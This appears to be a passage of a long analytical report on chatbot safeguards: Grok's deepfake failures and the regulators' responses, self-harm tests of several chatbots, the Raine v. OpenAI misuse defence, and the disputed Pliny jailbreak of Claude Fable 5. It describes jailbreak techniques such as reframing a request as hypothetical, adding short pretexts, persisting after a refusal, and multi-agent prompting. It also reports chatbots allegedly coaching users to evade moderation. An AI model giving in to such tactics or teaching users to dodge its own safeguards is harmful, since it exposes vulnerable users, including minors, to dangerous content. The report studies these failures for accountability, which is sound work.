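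Even that calculation assumes too much, because it treats the prompts as independent draws from one fixed pool. The reporters chose their own prompts, and some were follow-ups in the same conversation, where one success can make the next more likely. If the second batch contained harsher or milder requests than the first, the rate would have moved without any change to Grok. Sending one fixed list of prompts several times in each round would have avoided most of these problems. Reuters said it could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness.

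The timing adds more uncertainty. The first round began around the time of X's second announcement, so some of its prompts may have come before the limits took full effect. Malwarebytes places the second round five days after the first, but the gap was eleven days. The second round came five days after Reuters first asked for comment, so xAI already knew about the investigation and could have made changes in response.

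The limits were inadequate whether or not the rate fell. Nearly two weeks after the announcement, Grok still produced sexualised images for two-thirds of the second batch. Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. So other developers could already block such requests.

Counting every failure to produce the requested image may also overstate how often Grok refused. It described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no response or a generic error message, or made pictures of different people who did not seem to exist. Some of these failures may have been caused by a fault in the service rather than a safeguard.

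These requests also do not resemble circumvention. The reporters told Grok that the subject objected, which someone trying to get round a safeguard would normally hide. But they did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results do not show how Grok would have handled such requests.

X could object that the test went beyond what the company had promised. Its clearest commitment concerned edits on X, and Reuters agreed that Grok's public account there was no longer producing as many of the images. The objection is weaker for the tests by reporters in the UK, because X had promised to block such images where they are illegal, and a lawyer told Reuters that people who create sexualised images without consent can face prosecution there. Reuters did not break its results down by country, so they don't show how well X kept that promise.

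In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on the platform. Virginia alleges in its complaint that state investigators later found Grok's moderation inconsistent, and that the chatbot advised users to avoid the words that triggered moderation. If that is true, Grok helped users with some of the circumvention X complains about.

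### What the regulators require

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its second set of limits, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but continued its investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

The law requires X to take "proportionate measures" to keep people in the UK from encountering illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. X must also make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk and take illegal material down swiftly. A platform could therefore comply even if some illegal images got through, but could break the law by not properly assessing a new feature.

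In February, Ofcom announced its own behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Earlier that month, it had decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography.

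On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports, and X corrected it at once. Ofcom made no finding on X's duties to protect children but said it might return to them. It has not issued a provisional finding against X. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says Ofcom will give another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

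The European Commission sounded more certain at the start, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 5 January, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," Fortune (2026) reported. The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and announced an investigation on 26 January. It is applying the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify, assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services.

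X may not have met the first of those duties. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system. On that reading, X could be at fault even if its later patch had worked perfectly. The investigation was still open on 3 December.

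The Commission's powers have a gap similar to Ofcom's. AI Forensics wrote in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and app, where the most explicit material remained available. *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa* (Simões, 2026) reports that a new EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will achieve more than firm enforcement of the existing ones would.

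In the US, thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January. They accepted that its measures seemed to have reduced the volume of images, but wanted assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. These criteria are closer than the European standards to what a tester would measure, since testers can check whether a safeguard withstands variants of a request and repeated attempts. But the letter was only a demand, and it specified no success rate. California's attorney general sent a separate order on 16 January to stop generating explicit images without consent.

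### The court cases

Baltimore sued xAI in March under its consumer protection law, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, also under consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. A court would judge that claim by comparing the safeguards with the companies' promises, so a developer that promised little might escape liability even if its product was dangerous. Oregon also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, which does not depend on what the companies promised.

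If that claim reaches trial, the court may have to decide what "adequate" means for an image generator. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama would be useful evidence of what was feasible. Both states want court orders as well as money. Popular AI points out that an order's wording would determine how much freedom engineers have in choosing a repair.

More than a dozen lawsuits by individuals are also under way. In one proposed class action in California, a federal judge ruled in July that the women who brought it could keep using pseudonyms, and in September refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. These procedural rulings did not decide whether Grok's safeguards were good enough.

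In a class action that expanded in July, one plaintiff, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photograph of her, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). If the allegation is right, careful prompt wording can't be the whole explanation, because account monitoring should have caught a user who made so many images.

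In the UK, the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. The company argues in its defence that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. This argument does not rely on circumvention and would apply however the images were made.

The company has also gone to court with its claim that users attacked Grok. In July it sued a man who it says used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). It is now suing at least two people in the US. It may well win, because a user can break the rules whether or not the safeguards are any good, but for the same reason a win would not answer the objections from Virginia and Oregon.

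## Self-harm advice and the claim that users got round the safeguards

SpaceXAI blamed users for making forbidden pictures of other people. OpenAI made a similar argument after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 following months of conversations with ChatGPT. When his parents sued, OpenAI answered that he had bypassed its protections and broken its terms of use. The strength of that answer depends partly on how easily ordinary users could get past the protections, and two outside groups published tests of this in the summer of 2025.

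### The Northeastern study

Schoene and Canca, a computer scientist and an ethicist at Northeastern University in Boston, scripted two conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide, for their paper *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (2025). In each, the user's first question signalled that they intended to hurt themselves. Later messages presented the request as hypothetical or academic and asked for more detail. The user never withdrew the first message or explained that it had been research all along.

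The researchers tried the scripts on the paid and free versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-4o, and on Perplexity, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller chatbot called Pi. By their count, the safeguards on self-harm failed in every chatbot except free ChatGPT and Pi. The safeguards on suicide failed only in paid ChatGPT and Perplexity. A doctor went through the chatbots' claims with the researchers and helped them confirm that the information could be lethal.

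Schoene and Canca's count of failures is imprecise. They write in their introduction that five of the six systems gave enough information to answer the user's original question in at least one script, but their results table lists only four. They also concede that they set no rigorous threshold for failure. They count Claude as a failure on self-harm, although they describe it as staying at a high academic level and naming no explicit methods. A stricter definition would clear Claude and perhaps Gemini, which gave an overview but refused to go into detail.

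Each chatbot has one reported result per script, so the gap between paid and free ChatGPT could be chance. A change of model could also explain the gap, because the free account used up its GPT-4o allowance and the conversation continued on ChatGPT's standard model.

The more important finding, whatever the exact count, is that the chatbots that failed badly had mostly begun by correctly declining and suggesting help, then complied when the user described the same request differently. Schoene and Canca offer two explanations: the model failed to retain the opening message, or it gave more weight to the academic purpose than to the stated intention. They think the first is unlikely, since the models retained the rest of the conversation.

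They suggest that once a user discloses an intention to do serious harm, the safety response should be much harder to undo. They acknowledge that someone who hides the intention from the start would never trigger that response. A chatbot that refused everyone who asked about suicide would also fail researchers, novelists and worried parents.

### What the companies changed

Schoene and Canca notified OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic before publishing. On 31 July 2025, Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* (2025) reported that the researchers had received only automated acknowledgements after several attempts. Two days later, The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), a reprint of a Los Angeles Times article, reported that the companies had changed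 their models, which now shut down talk of self-harm when given the researchers' prompts.

Both reports can be true, because a company can patch a model without replying to the people who found the fault. But neither report identifies what any one company changed, and in the September version of their paper Schoene and Canca still described the problems as being resolved. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that it was working with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to vulnerable users, a statement that describes a general programme rather than a specific repair.

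In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) reran the Northeastern test on six newer models, including three versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All six responded safely in nearly 100% of cases. Reusing the same scripts is the weakest kind of retest, because they had been public for months and developers could have trained their models to handle them.

Schoene and Canca then ran a broader test. They held hundreds of conversations with eight chatbots about 16 mental health conditions, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Most models withstood repeated attempts to get round their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. This is a considerably better result than Mindgard got when it reworded its image requests, even though Schoene and Canca had reason to look for failures.

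The chatbots did much worse on the other conditions. With little prompting, they gave detailed and sensitive information about substance use, eating disorders and other problems, in some cases for a fictional user who was a minor. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all had failure rates of 81%. The identical figures suggest that the researchers may have counted conditions rather than conversations, since 13 out of 16 is 81%. If so, the rate shows how many conditions had a gap in the safeguards, but not how often a user would find one. Claude did best, and Grok matched Claude's Sonnet model.

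The repair covered many wordings but few topics. Schoene asked why companies that could do this for suicide had not done it for eating disorders or substance use. One likely reason is that the lawsuits and publicity were about suicide. It's hard to credit the improvement to her report in particular, because the Raine case and a change of models came in between. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both largely out of use by then, still gave specific information most consistently across the 16 conditions, which suggests that much of the improvement came with new models rather than patches to the old ones.

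Hiding the user's intention still made failure more likely, as the two researchers had expected. And the companies had still not replied to them.

### Twelve hundred answers from ChatGPT

*Fake Friend*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes the second test from that summer. The group opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. Researchers tried 20 prompts for each. ChatGPT began giving harmful advice within minutes, and when it refused, a short pretext was enough to get an answer.

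The group sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model. Researchers read all 1,200 answers and labelled 638 (53%) as harmful. Of those, 297 also offered a follow-up, such as a more personalised plan.

In the conversations, the group counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. That standard is reasonable for a 13-year-old, but it counts advice on hiding drunkenness at school the same as material on suicide. API requests also don't come from an account registered to a child, so 53% is not the rate of harmful answers that the invented teenagers would have seen in the app.

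The group calls its results "statistically significant", which means little without a comparison. If all 1,200 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If every prompt always got the same kind of answer, the test would amount to 60 observations, and the margin would be about 13 points. Even then, the rate would be at least 40% for prompts like these.

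Imran Ahmed, who runs the group, anticipated the defence that OpenAI would later use in court. He wrote that executives who dismissed the results as "rare misuse" would be overlooking how easy the answers were to reproduce. He also called the failures deliberately designed features of systems meant to flatter their users. The test supports his claim about reproducibility, but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI intended. Nor can it show how rare such requests are, because the researchers chose what to send. OpenAI has since estimated that around a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so such messages are common in absolute terms, even if few of those people ask for harmful information.

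OpenAI's reply to the group, given to the Associated Press, did not address the 53% figure. The company said it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

Stamatis and colleagues also reran these prompts, both as written and with a short pretext added. The newer OpenAI models gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm: plain / with pretext | Eating disorders: plain / with pretext | Substance abuse: plain / with pretext |
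|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% / 13% | 18% / 34% | 31% / 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% / 54% | 58% / 83% | 54% / 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% / 23% | 54% / 52% | 45% / 43% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure, so the improvement was not steady. The pretext made GPT-5.1 noticeably worse, but GPT-5.2 did slightly better with it. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 to recognise that pretext. But GPT-5.2 still gave harmful answers to between 29% and 54% of the plain prompts, which contained nothing meant to get round the safeguards.

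The same models were nearly perfect on the Northeastern scripts. The difference also appears for suicide and self-harm, so topic alone doesn't explain it. Part of it may come from a broader definition of harm. Part is probably because the Northeastern scripts open by signalling an intention to self-harm, which newer models have learned to recognise, while many of the other group's prompts are less direct.

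Stamatis and three of the five co-authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes a rival mental-health chatbot called Ash. Ash had a harmful rate of 6.2%, against 18% to 52% for the general models. The team tested the models through the API rather than as finished products, so the comparison leaves out any extra filters in ChatGPT itself.

Ash's caution also has a drawback. On a different set of questions about suicide, it directly answered only about 5% of those that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while all three GPT-5 models answered 100%. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who worked on a separate 2025 study of such questions, said in FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that cautious lawyers might want a chatbot to refuse anything containing the word "suicide", "and that's not what we want".

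### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI responded to worries about young users by announcing ChatGPT for Teens, a separate product for people aged 13 to 17 that it describes as having stronger built-in protections. It said it was putting teen safety first and encouraging users to seek support from real people.

*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and in October called it "unsafe" and an "unacceptable risk". Robbie Torney, who directs the non-profit's AI programmes, said parents would take the announcements as promising that the chatbot would tell them if their child was in trouble, would not act like a friend and would help with learning instead of doing the homework. He said the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old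 one in any of these ways. OpenAI says the product is safe for this age group.

This criticism differs from the earlier ones because it concerns features that don't work as advertised. A parent who relies on an alert that never comes may be worse off than one who never expected an alert. The criticism is also hard to answer by blaming the user, since a teenager who triggers no alert hasn't necessarily bypassed anything.

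### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence, product liability and failure to warn, among other claims. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework, and the conversations became more personal. His parents allege that it encouraged his suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. According to Courthouse News, they wrote that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever he expressed.

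OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts since years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a passage of the filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI pointed to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as the cause, to the extent that there was one.

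OpenAI relied on three rules in its terms in particular, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025). Teenagers could not use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and no user could bypass protective measures or use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

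OpenAI also invoked Section 230, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel. This US law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. It fits this case awkwardly because ChatGPT generated the answers. If it did apply, the court would not need to decide whether Adam got round the safeguards.

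Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI was trying to find fault with everyone else, including Adam, and that Adam had used ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work. The family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

Raine has since become part of a much larger proceeding, and the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) lists it among the cases. In early 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December there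 were 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) from Focal News, a small local site. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### From a broken rule to a shift in responsibility

OpenAI's misuse defence is that its terms forbid users to circumvent the safeguards, that Adam circumvented them, and that he is therefore at least partly responsible for what followed.

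Few people would dispute that the terms forbid users to get round safeguards, but the rule's effect is less clear. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in the version that took effect in October 2025, after Adam's death, warns that people who circumvent safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. That gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but not necessarily to shift liability for a death. California also generally allows minors to cancel contracts. OpenAI did little to enforce its rule on parental consent. In 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate registered as 13-year-olds, and nobody asked them for proof of consent.

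Whether Adam circumvented the safeguards depends on what "circumvented" means. If he lied about why he was asking, as OpenAI says, he did get round them in the ordinary sense, however simple the lie. But the New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had told him what kind of purpose would make such a request acceptable. If the logs confirm this, the product helped to defeat its own safeguard. The claim of circumvention is also harder to apply to the Northeastern conversations, where the user had already signalled an intention to self-harm and never took it back. Taken as a whole, those conversations gave no good reason to believe the new story.

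The 100 referrals to outside help show that the safeguards often worked, but they don't settle this point, because Schoene and Canca saw chatbots recommend help and then give dangerous information in the same conversation. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT brought it up 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. These figures count different things and can all be correct, but a court couldn't tell from them which harmful answers followed a disguised request and which followed a plain one.

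The last step, from the claim that a user got round the safeguards to the conclusion that the company is not responsible, is the weakest. Product liability law generally expects a manufacturer to allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee, and the word "unforeseeable" in OpenAI's filing suggests that its lawyers know how important foreseeability is. The Raines wrote in their complaint that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices.

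There is good evidence that teenagers in distress will keep pressing after a chatbot refuses, and that chatbots often give in. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots. When the simulated teenager kept pressing, failures rose by about 12 percentage points on substance misuse and about 10 on medication advice. When the chatbot had instructions to allow for a teenage user, the increases were smaller, at 4 and about 8 points. Such persistence is therefore ordinary behaviour, and adding these instructions is a fairly easy way to reduce the harm.

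However, *SAFE-Teen* appeared in November 2026 and the Northeastern paper came out three months after Adam died, so they can show that such conversations are predictable now, but not what OpenAI could have predicted in April 2025. But Schoene and Canca cite press reports from 2023 and 2024 about people who had died or hurt themselves after talking to chatbots, and 2023 research on getting models to drop their restrictions. A developer that followed its own field would have known about both.

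In May 2025, after withdrawing a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use the chatbot for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". This helps OpenAI because it supports the view that the company was slow to notice the change and didn't knowingly ignore it, though that is a weak defence against a claim of negligence.

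OpenAI's statement about long conversations weakens its case more. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post published on the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Outside researchers had not settled this question. The study Mehrotra worked on, for instance, didn't test longer exchanges.

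That kind of failure can happen without circumvention if the user simply keeps talking, which the product encourages, and Adam used it for about nine months. To blame circumvention for a particular answer, OpenAI would therefore have to show that the safeguard failed because he disguised the request, not because the conversation had gone on for so long, though both could have contributed. The post also came after his death, so it shows that the weakness existed but not when OpenAI learned of it. Internal test results from before April 2025 would be much better evidence, and the families' lawyers will presumably ask for them.

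OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Adam if the company's own system flagged him more than 200 times. A flag is a weak signal when around a million users a week show similar signs, and OpenAI could not have had a person read every conversation. But it could have made ChatGPT automatically more cautious with a flagged account, although this would have caused some unnecessary refusals.

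Even a successful misuse defence might not fully clear OpenAI. The company argues in its filing that Adam's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part", and California courts can divide fault between the parties. A jury could find that Adam broke the rules but that OpenAI should have expected users in his position to do so, and award reduced damages.

In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and they point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Proof that a teenager got past the safeguards with a simple story would therefore help the states on that charge more than it would help OpenAI.

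## Whether Pliny's outputs from Claude Fable 5 counted as a jailbreak

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case depends on showing that a user got past its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, denied that someone had really got past its own. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A day later Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" the model.

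Pliny reported using multi-agent prompting, in which several AI models, or several copies of one, divide up the work. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said this drew out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. The evidence consisted of screenshots and a text that Pliny presented as Fable 5's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins.

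### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which Anthropic described as a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately, so persuading the model to continue doesn't disable them.

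Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. A wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

If Fable 5 refused and then answered, as the remark about coaxing suggests, its refusal training failed, and Anthropic counts that training among the model's defences. Anthropic argues that the classifiers matter more, which is fair for the topics they cover. At launch, the company listed these as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). Psychological manipulation was not on the list, so refusal training may have been the main barrier to Pliny's outputs on that subject.

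Anthropic's tests before the launch don't refute Pliny's claim either. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But each request was a single message, whereas Pliny apparently kept going after refusals. Anthropic's own test was closer to Pliny's approach. It gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and let it go back and start again when blocked. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that some attempts at the simple ones worked.

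### Any forbidden output, or only dangerous help

Broadly defined, a jailbreak is any method that gets a model to produce something its developer designed it to withhold. Security researchers often use the word this way, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) seems to use it this way too in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, since he wrote that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days and didn't discuss how dangerous the results were.

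Anthropic's reply used the narrow definition of a jailbreak, which requires both that the core safeguards fail and that the output provide uplift, meaning real help towards serious harm. That definition is less demanding than the standard Daily Security Review says developers usually apply, which is a complete and reliable bypass of every filter.

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 how a certain kind of explosive works. The model declines, the user persists, and the model then writes a page of general chemistry that is also in a public encyclopedia. This is a jailbreak on the broad definition, because the model should have kept declining, but not on the narrow one, because the reader could have found the same page in a few minutes. The two sides could therefore agree on what happened in the conversation and still disagree about whether it was a jailbreak.

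If the page also explained how to overcome an obstacle that defeats most amateurs, and no public source explained this, the output would meet the second condition of the narrow definition too. Anthropic would then have to call it a jailbreak if the classifiers had let it through.

A harder case is a page of public facts drawn from thirty scattered sources, some of them unreliable, where the model has picked out the correct facts and put them in order. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic defined uplift as help that malicious actors "couldn't have received from other sources", such as search engines. A strict reading of that definition excludes the page, since a patient reader could have found every fact. However, the company's draft severity scale also gives weight to how much an output speeds up an expert's work, and the page might score quite highly on that measure. So the reply that Pliny's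 outputs contained public information is a good answer only if they resembled the encyclopedia page rather than this assembled one.

The best argument for the narrow definition is that Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a safety margin. Under the broad definition, a programmer who rewords a blocked question about an ordinary bug and gets an answer has jailbroken Fable 5, and a headline saying so would alarm people for no reason.

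The narrow definition is harder for outsiders to apply, though. They can apply the broad one by comparing an answer with the developer's rules, but the narrow one requires measuring uplift, which takes expertise in the dangerous field and knowledge of what other tools and sources already provide. Few hobbyists can do this, and those who can may not want to publish their reasoning. The developer therefore tends to make the decision, even though it has an interest in the result.

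The verdict on the same output can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, this would have been a severe jailbreak if no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability. Comparing a model with other available tools is a sensible way to measure danger but an odd way to decide whether a safeguard worked. It also makes a developer's failures look less serious whenever a competitor's model starts giving out the same material.

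Anthropic uses a broader definition of a jailbreak elsewhere. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably elicits "policy-violating responses" whatever the request, and a narrow jailbreak as one that depends on the particular question or context. The company pays only for substantial harmful information, but its definitions don't require uplift.

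Anthropic's public statements on Fable 5 also shifted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), the company wrote that the "potential jailbreaks" disclosed to it were either benign or minor findings with "no Mythos-specific uplift". Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. "No Mythos-specific uplift" is a weaker claim than "no uplift", because an answer could help an attacker and still fit the description if a weaker model would have given the same help.

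By 30 June Anthropic was defining jailbreaks simply as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it described those reported for Fable 5 so far as minor. It did not mention Pliny and may have had only other reports in mind, but if it was including Pliny's, it had moved from "not a jailbreak" to "a minor jailbreak" in about three weeks. Either way, the later wording is better because it lets a company admit that a safeguard failed and then argue about how much harm the failure could do.

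### Which model had answered

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). People could also use Opus 4.8 directly, so an answer from it gives an attacker nothing that wasn't available before Fable 5 launched. If Pliny's chemistry material came from Opus 4.8, the classifier had worked as intended, and any jailbreak was of the older model.

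SecurityWeek doesn't report which outputs Anthropic attributed to another model, or which model that was. Opus 4.8 is the obvious candidate, but Pliny's multi-agent method could also have caused confusion. If the agents ran on different models, one could have written a passage that another included in its own output.

Anthropic says it tells users whenever Opus 4.8 takes over, but a screenshot may leave out the notice. Asking the chatbot which model it is would not help much, since its answer may be wrong.

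Anthropic's early figure, that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, is a poor guide to Pliny's sessions because it is an average over ordinary use. Questions about hacking and chemistry are exactly the kind that trigger a fallback, so fallbacks were probably far more common in Pliny's sessions.

If the outputs came from Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, Pliny's task was also easier than it looked. 0DIN, which tests models against catalogues of known attacks, counted 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because testing stopped when Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June to comply with a US government order. Even so, the gap is large enough that forbidden output from Opus 4.8 is much weaker evidence of skill, or of a new danger, than forbidden output from Fable 5. 0DIN says Pliny's post led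 to the government's order, but Anthropic says the order resulted from a separate report by Amazon researchers.

For a short time after launch, the absence of a notice didn't guarantee a normal answer from Fable 5 either. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's safety documentation, which said that Fable 5 would still answer requests to help develop advanced AI models, but that Anthropic would make those answers less effective without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it told Wired that it would make the limits visible and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff", Willison reported. None of the subjects Pliny listed was AI development, so the hidden limits probably didn't affect the disputed outputs, but they gave outsiders a reason to be wary of relying on what Fable 5 displayed.

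Anthropic was much better placed than outsiders to find out which model wrote each answer. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks, so it could presumably look this up if it could identify Pliny's account. Its statement that some outputs came from elsewhere therefore deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the company deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, so unless it made an exception, the best record of what happened was gone by about 10 July.

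### What evidence would settle it

Full transcripts that recorded which model produced each message would resolve most of the factual dispute. They would show what Pliny asked, how often the model refused and whether a classifier intervened. Pliny posted screenshots, which can prove that an answer existed but not how typical it was. Daily Security Review wrote soon after the launch that neither side had published the full technical record and that nobody had independently verified either position.

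The alleged system prompt is weak evidence that Pliny jailbroke the model. Anthropic had not confirmed that it was genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Comparing it with the prompts Anthropic publishes wouldn't show whether it was. When Willison examined the later Fable 5.1, he found that the company publishes only a core prompt and adds instructions depending on which features are switched on, so extra passages in Pliny's text could be real. Even if the prompt is genuine, getting Claude to reveal it would not be a jailbreak on the broad definition, because Anthropic says it doesn't try to prevent that.

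Whether the outputs were dangerous is a question for experts in chemistry and computer security, ideally ones who work for neither side and don't know which model wrote what. Anthropic examined the examples and announced its conclusion, but the reply that SecurityWeek reported doesn't grade individual outputs or name any of the public sources where the same information could be found. Citing them would have been an easy way to support the claim, although for some subjects publishing a list of good sources might be unwise.

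The remaining check is to give other models the same requests. Anthropic did this with the Amazon report and named the models that could match Fable 5's results. Its reported reply to Pliny doesn't include this comparison.

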